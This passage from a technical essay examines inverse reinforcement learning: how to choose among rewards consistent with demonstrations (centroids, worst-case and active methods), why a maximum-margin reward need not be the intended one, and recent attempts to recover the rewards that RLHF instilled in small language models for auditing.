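A third centre is the centroid, the average of all the consistent weights. It suits a designer who wants a small average loss over the set and accepts that the worst case may be larger. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that planning with the average reward minimises the average loss. The proof is short for linear rewards. The loss of policy π under weights w is the best value available under w minus w·μ(π). Averaging over w gives a constant minus w̄·μ(π), where w̄ is the centroid and the constant doesn't depend on π. The policy with the smallest average loss is therefore the best policy under w̄.

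The Bayes point machine of Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell is a precedent from classification. Many planes can separate the same training points, and the ideal prediction for a new point is a vote among all of them. The Bayes point machine approximates this vote with the single plane at the centre of mass of the separating planes. The margin rule comes from the support vector machine, whose plane can be far from that centre when the set of separating planes is long and thin.

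With two features and weights of length 1, the consistent set is an arc, and all three centres are its midpoint. With three features, the set is a patch of a sphere, and the centres can be far apart. Suppose the demonstrations determine one trade-off closely and another loosely, leaving a thin triangle of directions that is 12° long and tapers from 2° wide to a point. The triangle is small enough that flat geometry closely approximates the centres' positions.

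| Centre | Distance from the wide end | Angle to the nearest edge | Angle to the farthest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incenter | 0.9° | 0.9° | 11.1° |
| Centroid | 4.0° | 0.7° | 8.0° |
| Circumcenter | 6.0° | 0.5° | 6.0° |

The incenter is at the wide end because only there can a direction be far from all the edges, so it is a poor guess if the intended weights are near the narrow tip. The circumcenter is in the middle of the triangle's length, where a small error in the demonstrations could put it outside the set. The centroid is between them because more of the triangle's area is near the wide end. The maximum-margin rule could return any direction inside this triangle, depending on how far the three alternatives that form its sides are from the expert.

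Exact centroids are also hard to compute when there are many features, so learners usually draw many consistent weight vectors at random and average them.

### What the expert's mistakes reveal

The three centres assume an expert who always acts optimally. Bayesian and maximum entropy methods instead assume that the expert usually picks better actions and sometimes picks worse ones, with probabilities that depend on the reward. Under these methods, the expert's mistakes also provide evidence about the reward.

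Suppose the robot's expert picks one of the four policies each day, with probability proportional to e raised to the policy's value. The table shows how often the expert picks each policy under two weight vectors that would be indistinguishable if the expert always picked the best policy.

| Policy | Weights (0.4, 0.3) | Weights (0.3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 45% | 43% |
| A | 37% | 26% |
| B | 17% | 29% |
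| Z | 1% | 1% |

The expert follows A more than twice as often as B under the first weights and slightly less often than B under the second, so a long enough recording would be enough to distinguish the two sets of weights. But under this model, every departure from optimal behavior counts as evidence about preferences. If the robot was out of order on some days, the inferred weights would make idling almost as good as working.

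The two common versions of this idea differ in how the expert evaluates an action. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the expert values each action as if every later action will be the best one. In the maximum causal entropy method, the expert expects to keep acting randomly and gets a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. The Bayesian method also has a prior over rewards, and a learner minimises its average loss by planning with the posterior mean reward. The centroid is this mean when the prior is uniform and the expert never makes a mistake.

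Either assumption leaves much less ambiguity if the learner knows the exact probability of every action. In an environment with ten states and four actions, a reward that may differ for every state-action pair consists of 40 numbers. Lazzati and Metelli show that the rewards consistent with a perfect expert who takes one action in each state can vary in all 40 directions. The rewards consistent with either kind of noisy expert vary in only ten, one for each state.

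Over a fixed list of alternatives, maximum-margin selection is also a limiting case of the maximum entropy model, in which the expert is noisy but almost never makes a mistake. If the expert follows E every day, longer weight vectors always fit better, so the designer must limit the length of w. With a limit of 1, the direction (1, 1) gives E a probability of 57.6%, compared with 56.0% for (4, 5). With a limit of 10, the chance of a departure from E is roughly the sum of e^(−lead) over the alternatives, and the smallest lead dominates that sum. The direction (4, 5) now fits better, with a 0.017% chance of a departure compared with 0.085% for (1, 1). As the limit grows, the best-fitting direction approaches the maximum-margin one.

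### Playing against the worst weights

Sometimes a designer knows which features are good and which are bad, but not how much each matters. Syed and Schapire use this knowledge directly. They define the features so that more of each is better, which means that no weight is negative, and require the weights to add up to 1. They then set up a game in which the learner picks a policy, an opponent picks the weights, and the learner's score is its lead over the expert:

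v* = max over π of min over w of w·(μ(π) − μE).

The opponent's best reply puts all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert. The learner therefore maximizes its smallest lead over the expert on any single feature. It can always score 0 by copying the expert, so v* is never negative.

Suppose the demonstrator at the robot's site follows A on half the days and B on the other half, which gives feature expectations of (4.5, 4). Only w = 0 makes this behaviour optimal, so every centre is undefined and a margin method without slack returns nothing. Solving the game still gives a useful policy, which follows E on three days out of four and B on the fourth. Its feature expectations are (5, 4.5), which is 0.5 more than the demonstrator's on both features, so it does better by 0.5 under every weight vector the game allows.

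The gain over the expert comes entirely from knowing the sign of each feature's weight. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire suggest listing it twice, once as it is and once negated. If every feature appears in both forms, v* is 0 and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. A wrong sign is worse than an uncertain one, because the robot would depart from the expert's behavior in the wrong direction.

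The game produces a policy, not an estimate of the intended reward. The opponent's weights in the example, (1/3, 2/3), are only the ones that hurt the robot most. The game also compares the robot with the expert in the same environment, so demonstrations at one site don't help the robot choose at another. Syed and Schapire's no-expert version would give P and Q equal probability at the second site, which guarantees 0.5 but ignores everything the robot saw at the first.

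*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) later turned the game into a single linear programme. Its unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the robot takes each action in each state, plus a number B that can't exceed the robot's lead on any feature. The programme maximizes B. Dividing the count for an action by the total for its state gives the probability of taking that action. The result is one ordinary policy, so there is no need to pick a policy at random at the start of each run. The programme ran up to a hundred times faster than the earlier algorithm.

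### Best case, worst case and average case

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods by how they handle the ambiguity when the learned reward has to work in a new environment. Using a best-case method means picking some reward that fits and hoping it is the intended one. Lazzati and Metelli put Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method in this group because it does not control which of the fitting rewards it returns. Worst-case methods minimize the largest possible loss, which can make them too cautious. Average-case methods minimize the expected loss under a prior over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli place margin maximization in a fourth group, close to the best-case methods. They call it a heuristic whose justification mostly applies to imitation in the original environment.

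They favour the average case but object to its usual prior, which treats every reward between −1 and 1 as equally likely. That prior makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data, even though it seems neutral.

Their example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay or move permanently to the second, where it has two actions that both keep it there. With a discount factor close to 1, only the reward that the agent repeats forever matters. Staying in the first state is best only if its reward is the largest of the three random rewards, which happens a third of the time. Each of the two policies that stay is therefore optimal with probability 1/6, and each of the two that move with probability 1/3. Moving is more likely to be best because the second state offers two chances of a high reward.

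If the learner knows the expert's action in every state, this bias does no harm by itself, because the prior weight of the observed policy cancels out and only the spread of rewards within the set consistent with that policy affects the average. The bias matters when the expert never visits some states, because several policies then remain possible. Lazzati and Metelli also show that, for an optimal expert, the bias disappears on average if the environment is random.

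Their replacement prior is uniform over rewards whose values are limited in size, where the limit applies to the best value available from each state and to the loss from taking any action other than the best. Under this prior, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. It also makes the average reward easy to find. Any reward that makes the expert optimal has the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average V of the next state) − c(s, a),

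where V is the best value available from each state and c(s, a) is the loss from taking action a. This loss is 0 for the expert's action. For any other action, it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a limit C. The values V are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero. The average reward is therefore 0 for the expert's action and −C/2 for every other, and rescaling turns these into 1 and 0.

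That is the entire learned reward in the states the expert visits. In the other states, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, because any of them might be the best. A learner needs only a record of what the expert did in each state. If the expert visits 100 states and reaches each of them in at least 5% of runs, about 150 runs that are long enough will recover this reward exactly with 95% probability. For the maximum causal entropy expert, the average reward of an action is the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it.

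The drawback of this simplicity is that the reward is tied to the expert's actions, whatever their results. On the strip of three squares, going forward earns 1 everywhere and going back earns 0. If the robot's controls were reversed, so that "forward" moved it towards the depot, a robot planning with this reward would press "forward", end up at the depot and stay there. A reward that depends only on the square, such as 1 for the customer's door, would lead it to press "back" and deliver the parcel.

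Lazzati and Metelli tested almost exactly this change. In a 10-by-10 grid, they reversed the arrow actions and found that their method tries to replay the expert's actions. They present the simulations as illustrations and don't measure how well the resulting behaviour serves an intended reward. They acknowledge that Fu, Luo and Levine had already shown that the logarithm reward can lead to errors in new environments and had added assumptions to avoid them.

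Some of the method's limits come from its prior, which counts every visited state equally, whether the expert goes there on every run or almost never. The prior is also tied to the environment of the demonstrations and may favour some policies in another one. The method works only when the designer can list all the states. Its rewards have no features connecting one state with another, unlike the linear rewards in the robot example, so it can't use what the expert did in one place to predict what the expert would want elsewhere.

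### Planning for the whole set

A robot doesn't have to settle on one reward if it can choose a policy that does acceptably under every reward in the consistent set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), the learner chooses the output that minimizes the largest loss over that set. The output can be a policy for a new environment, a prediction of how much better one policy is than another, or a reward function.

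At the robot's second site, choosing P or Q outright can lose 0.45 over all consistent weights of length 1, while choosing between them with equal probability loses at most 0.22. So if the robot may choose at random, the best plan for the whole set of weights has a smaller worst-case loss at this site than the best plan for any single consistent reward that prefers P or Q.

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the demonstrations for the task. If the designer had no demonstrations and knew only that both weights are non-negative, the same coin toss could lose 0.5. The demonstrations at the first site therefore removed more than half of the worst-case loss at the second. If the remaining loss is too large, the designer knows to collect more feedback before using the robot.

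Like the margin rules, this approach requires a limit on the size of the rewards. For a new environment, the worst-case problem is generally hard to solve, for a reason similar to the one that makes the circumcenter hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only one task, estimating how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. They also found that when the learner has to output a reward, the most robust one may lie outside the consistent set, in which case it can't be the expert's actual reward.

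### Choosing where to watch the expert

A designer who can still ask for demonstrations can make the set smaller, depending on the site. If the robot's expert works at the second site and chooses P, the range of directions shrinks from 36.9° to 18.4°, and the circumcenter's guaranteed bound on loss falls from 0.32 to 0.16. A site where the choice is between two extra parcels and giving way to one pedestrian would not shrink the set, because the parcels score higher under all the consistent weights.

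*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making this choice. The learner has a fixed collection of environments that share the expert's reward but respond differently to actions, such as a driving simulator with several road conditions. In each round, the learner picks one environment and the expert gives a demonstration in it. The method is suited to cases where the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is expensive.

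Their theory is about a maximum causal entropy expert with linear weights and a known level of randomness. Earlier work had shown that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for such an expert, because a change in the weights that doesn't affect the expert's behaviour in one environment can affect it in another.

Villin and colleagues measure how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would change if the weights changed slightly in each direction. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then picks the environment that is most informative about the directions in which its estimate is least certain. Errors in those directions would also do the most damage in that environment.

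The worst loss across the collection provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. The guarantee starts only after the first phase, which the proof requires to be much longer than was necessary in the experiments. In those experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

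If the designer assumes the wrong level of randomness for the expert, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error that grows with the expert's shortfall. An expert who never makes a mistake reveals less per site, because each choice between two options shows only which side of a line the weights are on. Even with ideally chosen sites, the robot would need seven more choices to narrow its range from 36.9° to 0.3°.

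## Does a large margin indicate the intended reward?

A learner that cannot choose where to watch the expert must pick a reward from whatever range its recordings leave. If it picks by maximum margin, people may read the result as a finding about what the expert wants. The argument for reading it this way has four steps:

1. The expert behaves optimally under the intended reward.
2. People demonstrate tasks in which the intended reward makes good behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.
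3. So, among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, one that puts the expert further ahead is more likely to be the intended one.
4. A reward chosen this way will also be right in new places.

This argument matters to someone who wants to know the expert's goals or use the weights elsewhere. It isn't needed for imitation, because a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations does about as well as the expert under any weights.

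Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximize a reward that is linear in known features, not that the expert succeeds. The delivery robot's expert hurried on 40% of days, so requiring the expert to be optimal left only weights under which hurrying was as good as the intended policy. But the other steps are doubtful even if the expert never makes a mistake.

### Close calls

Suppose the delivery robot's expert intends the weights (4, 3). The expert's policy E is then worth 36 and policy A, which hurries, is worth 34, so E leads by less than 6%. Under the maximum-margin weights, (4, 5), E is worth 44, while A and policy B, which gives way too often, are each worth 38, so E's lead over A grows to 14%. The rule widens the smallest gap between E and the other policies as far as the demonstrations allow, which makes hurrying a worse mistake than it is under the intended weights.

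The best option often has only a small lead over the next best, because most tasks have several sensible ways of doing them. For a choice on a continuous scale, such as driving speed, a small lead is usually unavoidable. The value rises towards the best speed and falls after it, so the curve is normally flat at the top. If driving 10 km/h too fast lowers the value by 1 unit, driving 1 km/h too fast lowers it by only about 0.01.

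Clear cases, which people might still prefer to demonstrate, rule out no plausible reward if the expert's choice would be clearly best under all of them. A good teacher therefore looks for close calls, which are more informative but least likely to have a wide margin. At the second site, for example, the expert's choice between one more parcel (P) and giving way to one more pedestrian (Q) halves the range of weights.

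### The margin depends on the site

The margin also depends on what else the expert could have done. Suppose the robot works on a street where hurrying is impossible, so the only alternatives are B and the idle policy Z. The expert's goals and behavior are the same, but the rule now returns weights in the direction (3, −1), which penalize giving way to pedestrians.

| | A, B and Z available | Only B and Z available |
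|---|---|---|
| Direction of the learned weights | (4, 5) | (3, −1) |
| Margin | 0.94 | 4.43 |
| Angle from the intended weights (4, 3) | 14° | 55° |

The margin is nearly five times larger on the street where the learned weights are much further from the intended ones. If the robot used the weights (3, −1) on the original street, it would hurry, because A is worth 19 under them and E is worth 14. The margin is large on the restricted street because B and Z are both poor policies. A designer therefore can't use its size to judge how far to trust the weights.

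### How much a wide margin could tell

Even if people prefer clear cases, a large margin is weak evidence of the intended reward. Suppose that every direction in the robot's consistent set is equally likely beforehand, and that the chance of the expert demonstrating at a site is proportional to the smallest lead there. A demonstration at the original site then raises the probability that the expert values pedestrians more than parcels from 50% to 62%. The maximum-margin rule always returns (4, 5), so it would still be wrong about which matters more 38% of the time. If the expert instead avoids sites where the smallest lead is below 0.3 but has no preference among the rest, the direction (4, 3), with a lead of 0.4, remains as likely as (4, 5).

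A stronger argument for large margins is that an expert who sometimes makes mistakes will make them most often when two options are close in value, so a long record without mistakes suggests that no alternative was close. If each policy's probability is again proportional to e raised to its value, an expert with weights (3, 4) follows E on 97.6% of days, and one with weights (4, 3) does so on 88.1%. Ten days of E in a row are then 2.8 times as likely under (3, 4), which has the larger margin.

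A careful expert also leaves a clean record. Doubling the weights from (4, 3) to (8, 6) keeps the same goals but makes mistakes rarer, so this expert follows E on 98.2% of days. The ten-day record is then more likely under the direction with the smaller margin. The learner has to know how careful the expert is to use the record as evidence about the margin.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir model this carefulness as a number that represents confidence in the expert's ability to choose good actions. They take this number as given and do not infer it from the recordings. They also state that, for an optimal and fully known expert, Ng and Russell's programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, so the programme's preference for few non-zero rewards comes from the prior.

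Ramachandran and Amir doubt that any single reward can represent the uncertainty about the reward that remains after the demonstrations. In one of their examples, an agent keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any of the three would explain the choice.

### A classifier that recognizes the expert

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes Abbeel and Ng's weights as a classifier in his Arbital post, and notes that this classifier need not be the reward people care about. He thinks "classifier" and "reward function" are both reasonable names, because the process should converge towards a reward for successful, human-like performance. However, the process may fail when the learner can't do everything the human does.

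In his example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot learn to do. The classifier may then label anyone who collects a star as human, and a learner trained to collect stars may end up with very few points.

Suppose the human expert in the example cares only about points, and earns 10 points and one star per game. The learner's first policy also earns 10 points but no star. The expert beats this policy only on stars, so the maximum-margin weights reward stars and ignore points. The learner's best policy under these weights earns 2 points per game and a star in one game out of ten. When both policies are compared with the expert, the maximum-margin weights make a star worth 80 points.

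| | Points | Stars | Value under the learned weights | Value under the intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Learner's first policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Learner chasing stars | 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

The learned reward has a margin of about 1 after scaling to length 1, but it gives the learner no reason to prefer 10 points to 2. The intended reward has a margin of zero because the learner's first policy already plays as well as the human.

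Once the list contains a policy that does the task as well as the expert, the expert's margin (its smallest lead over any policy in the list) is at most zero under the intended reward. If other weights still give a positive margin, the rule will choose those instead of the intended ones. A large margin late in the search may therefore reflect a habit of the expert's that has nothing to do with the task.

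Christiano proposes that the human inspect the classifier and change the demonstration. Here the human would play again without collecting stars, and the learner would train a new classifier that couldn't use that difference. In harder games, the human and the learner may play in completely different ways, and the human may need an AI system's help to produce a demonstration the learner can match. The remedy requires someone who can tell which differences matter, which is part of what the learner was supposed to learn.

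### Taking the weights elsewhere

Ramachandran and Amir describe the reward as the most "succint, robust and transferable" representation of a task. Arora and Doshi write more cautiously that another agent that shares the expert's environment and goals can use a learned reward as it is, and that the reward is a useful basis when the agents differ mildly. Both claims are most plausible for the expert's actual reward, and neither establishes that a reward chosen for its margin will transfer equally well.

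The analogy with classification doesn't help here either. A wide margin helps a classifier label new points because they come from the same source as the training points, but a new site can involve trade-offs that never came up at the old one. The analogy would hold only if the learner had demonstrations from many sites drawn from the same source as the new ones. A single street counts as one example, however many policies are possible there.

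The effect of the error depends on the angle between the maximum-margin weights and the intended weights. Suppose a robot must choose between two options, and the difference between their feature expectations is equally likely to point in any direction. Two weight vectors at an angle θ then rank the options differently with probability θ/180°. The maximum-margin weights (4, 5) and the intended weights (4, 3) are 14.5° apart, so they rank the options differently in 8% of such choices.

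With more features, the disagreement can be much worse. The rule gives zero weight to a feature that did not vary among the support policies, such as the number of pedestrians struck. If the intended weights are (4, 3, −1000) and the rule returns (4, 5, 0), the angle between them is almost 90° and the two rewards disagree on about half of all such choices, even though the learned reward reproduces the expert's behaviour perfectly on the original street.

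### Tests against a known reward

In simulations, researchers can choose the reward, generate demonstrations from it and compare the learned reward with the original. They can also measure the learned policy's performance in the same environment and in a new one, and the three measures often give conflicting results. The older comparisons all come from researchers proposing a rival to the margin methods.

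In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir compared their Bayesian method, which averages over many sampled rewards, with Ng and Russell's programme. They generated random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a Gaussian distribution. One simulated expert had learned by trial and error but stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came much closer to the true reward, and its policies lost less value. However, the programme assumes an optimal expert, and neither expert was optimal. The distance measure also penalizes differences in the size of the rewards, and the size of the programme's rewards depends on the bound Rmax.

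Choi and Kim's gridworld test, in which maximum margin planning returned accurate weights but poor policies, also included Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching method. With 36 features, the plain version of policy matching returned weights 3.77 from the true ones, more than four times as far as maximum margin planning's, but its policies lost only 0.15 in value, about a seventieth as much. The maximum entropy method's weights were 6.05 from the true ones, and its policies lost 0.33 in value.

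Choi and Kim's own Bayesian method didn't always recover the true reward. In their car race, the expert's true weights were 1 for reaching the goal, 0.1 for high speed and 0 for everything else. The method returned 0.29 for high speed and −0.19 for leaving the track, which had a true weight of 0.

Neu and Szepesvári compared policies directly. They built rewards from five random features on a 10 by 10 grid and recorded ten 100-step runs from an optimal expert. The error is the squared difference between the learned and expert action probabilities, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. "Natural gradients" is the version of policy matching that measures each update by how much it changes the policy.

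| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | Plain gradients | Abbeel and Ng's maximum-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Mixed together by a random matrix | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With random noise added | 0.0163 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The margin method has the largest error in every row, even though Neu and Szepesvári reported the best policy it found in 100 rounds. The middle row is the most informative, because mixing the features changes only how the true reward is represented, not whether the learner can represent it. However, the test favours policy matching, which minimizes this kind of error directly, while Abbeel and Ng's method aims for a policy of equal value. The results on the original features also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.1476 for the margin method.

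Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the learned driver on a new stretch of highway. Their method, FIRL, builds its own features and discards irrelevant ones. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method, with maximum margin planning and with MMPBoost, which adds learned features. The table shows the results for a driver with a "lawful" style.

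| Method | Mispredicted actions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from a speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Maximum margin planning mispredicted only four percentage points more actions than FIRL but drove at less than half the expert's speed. Levine and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant features, which also kept the standard version of MMPBoost from learning a reasonable reward. Starting MMPBoost from a single relevant speed feature corrected its average speed, but on the new highway the resulting policy sometimes sped in the right lane, which the expert did not do. Abbeel and Ng's method is meant to reduce the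 distance from the expert's feature expectations, but it barely beat the random policy on that measure. One possible reason is that the method's guarantee covers a mixture of policies, while a single learned reward produces only one.

Larian and colleagues tested transfer more directly, using fifty small grids. Their maximum-margin learner had no loss on unseen grids when a teacher who knew the reward had picked the grids and feedback it learned from. Such feedback leaves little room for error, so most selection rules would do well with it. The result therefore supports choosing feedback carefully more than it supports maximizing the margin.

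### Reading a reward back from a language model

Researchers can also test this on language models by training a model on a known reward and then trying to recover that reward. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts a model so that its outputs score highly under a reward function, normally one learned from people's judgements. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models with a reward that gives toxic text a low score. The models have 70 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

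In their method, the trained model is the expert and the model before RLHF provides the alternatives. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the entries in the original model's internal representation of a text. For each pair of outputs, let x be the expert output's reward minus the alternative's. The training loss is −x if x is positive and −2x if x is negative.

This loss has the same form as Ng and Russell's objective for recorded runs. The paper's algorithm instead maximizes the smallest gap, as Abbeel and Ng do, which can lead to different weights. The printed loss also has no minimum, because once the total lead is positive, scaling up the weights always reduces the loss. The size of the reward therefore depends on when training stops.

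Joselowitz and colleagues tested the recovered rewards on 500 sentences that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They then reran RLHF from the original model, using the recovered reward instead of the true one, and measured how often the new model produced toxic text.

| | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reported in the main text | 84.15% | 88.52% |
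| Non-toxic test sentences recognized (appendix) | 99.2% | 74.0% |
| Toxic test sentences recognized (appendix) | 50% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy implied by the appendix | 74.6% | 84.6% |
| Toxic outputs before RLHF | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Toxic outputs after RLHF with the true reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Toxic outputs after RLHF with the recovered reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

The appendix figures imply lower accuracy than the main text reports. Retraining with the recovered reward cut the smaller model's toxicity about as much as the true reward did, which is encouraging. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward hardly reduced its toxicity.

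Agreement with the human labels doesn't show that the method found the reward used to train the model. On the test sentences, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the true reward's classification only 72% of the time. Where they disagreed, the recovered reward matched the human label slightly more often than the true reward did. The method may have learned toxicity from its training sentences instead of from the model's behavior. Each training round drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a pool of 1,500, which is also the size of the labelled training set. If these were the labelled sentences, the experiment shows that a linear classifier can recognize toxicity, which is easier than inferring a model's goals.

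The recovered rewards can also change sharply when the true reward barely changes. When Joselowitz and colleagues reworded a neutral notice about deleting a Wikipedia page, the true reward went from 5.21 to 5.28, but the recovered rewards fell from 14.29 to 6.62 for the smaller model and from 18.28 to 7.75 for the larger one. In another test, they removed an insult from a complaint, which raised the true reward from 1.28 to 4.13 but the smaller model's recovered reward only from 1.37 to 1.39. A model trained on such a reward could become more likely to use certain phrasings.

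They also tried to recover rewards after RLHF runs that had barely changed the models. The smaller model's reward then classified every test sentence as non-toxic, scoring non-toxic sentences about 406 on average and toxic ones about 407. The huge size of these scores is uninformative because the method had no real difference between expert and alternative to learn from.

### Many rewards from one run

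In the successful case, Joselowitz and colleagues saved the smaller model's reward after each of 60 rounds. Eight of these rewards had similarly high scores on the classification test, but some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues "view the non-identifiability of rewards as a strength", because different rewards could reflect different human preferences. A practitioner could choose the one that suits the task or combine several.

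However, the variation in this experiment can't come from differences between people, because one reward trained the expert and the eight candidates are snapshots of a single training run. Choosing among them is reasonable for someone who wants a useful toxicity filter, but for an auditor who wants to know what the model learned to pursue, the spread among the candidates measures what the method failed to determine.

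Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), a group that includes several of the same researchers, take this second view in *The Alignment Auditor*. They criticize earlier methods for returning a single reward estimate that may be overconfident, and instead infer a probability distribution over the weights. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, and each pair of outputs counts as a noisy preference for the trained model's output. A weight that the pairs don't affect keeps its wide prior, so an auditor can see that it is undetermined. The maximum-margin rule would return zero for the same weight without showing that it is undetermined.

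Bou and colleagues process the pairs in rounds and check that the distribution over weights narrows as data accumulate. A narrow distribution can still settle around the wrong weights if the features leave out something that matters. They therefore also retrain the original model with the average reward, and report reductions in toxicity comparable to those from the true reward.

### Forcing close calls apart

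*Learning from Failures* most directly tests whether a wider margin brings a reward closer to the true one. It uses four language models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, trained by RLHF to be less toxic, and 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model family. The standard maximum-margin method requires the trained model's output to score at least 0.8 higher than the original model's output in every pair.

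The paper's new method looks for "failures" and requires a larger margin on them. In one version, a failure is an output that the learned reward classifies differently from a toxicity label. In the other, it is a pair whose two outputs get nearly equal scores or are ranked in the wrong order. The second version assumes that nearly equal scores are a mistake to correct. The paper also tests both versions with a maximum entropy loss, which gives failures more influence instead of a larger margin.

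The table gives results for the 410-million-parameter model. F1 combines the precision and recall of the reward as a toxicity classifier, and AUC is the chance that the reward ranks a random preferred text above a random rejected one. STARC measures how far the learned scores are from the true ones after adjusting for scale and offset, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | AUC (higher is better) | STARC (lower is better) |
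|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from close scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from close scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

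Forcing close scores apart improved classification but moved the reward further from the true one. For the maximum-margin method, F1 rose from 0.747 to 0.770, while the STARC error rose from 0.686 to 0.850, far more than the variation between runs. According to the paper's text, the version without labels has the lowest STARC error, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

The result makes sense if many replies with close scores also have close true rewards. Two harmless replies to the same prompt may deserve almost the same score, and a method that requires a gap between them has to favor one without good reason. Labels avoid some of this problem because they add information about the true reward, and with labels both methods moved slightly closer to it.

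*Learning from Failures* also proves that requiring larger margins shrinks the set of possible rewards, and presents this as a reduction in ambiguity. But the set shrinks because the designer imposed a stricter requirement, not because there is more evidence. The requirement may exclude the true reward if that reward makes some pairs nearly equal.

The standard maximum-margin method did slightly better than maximum entropy on AUC and STARC and slightly worse on F1, so these results don't show that either is generally better at recovering rewards. Retraining with a failure-aware reward reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with about 9% for a standard reward and 4% for the true one. A reward can therefore help reduce toxicity without accurately describing what the model learned.

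### Using frequencies instead of a margin

A model trained with RLHF may not be an optimal expert, because RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The trained model therefore maximizes the reward minus this penalty, and an output with a lower reward can remain common because the original model produced it often.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use this fact to recover the reward without a margin. With a penalty of strength β, the best trained model produces a response with probability proportional to

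(probability under the original model) × e^(reward/β).

If one response becomes four times as common after training and another stays equally common, the first has a reward higher by β × ln 4, or about 1.4β. Small differences in reward therefore appear as small changes in frequency, and a near-tie in reward between two responses is informative.

There are too many possible responses to compute these probabilities for every one. Beigi and colleagues instead mix one response from the trained model with several from the original model and train a network to identify the trained model's response. They use the network's score for each response as the reward. They report that this reward's correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89 in every configuration they tested. Models trained on the recovered reward won between 48% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons with the original RLHF models.

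Beigi and colleagues accept that several rewards can produce the same behaviour. They want a reward that explains the change and supports further analysis, such as finding which features lead a model to exploit flaws in its reward, but it need not be the exact reward used in training. The formula determines reward differences only between responses to the same prompt, because each prompt has its own constant. For responses that neither model produces, there are no frequencies to compare, so the network's rewards are guesses.
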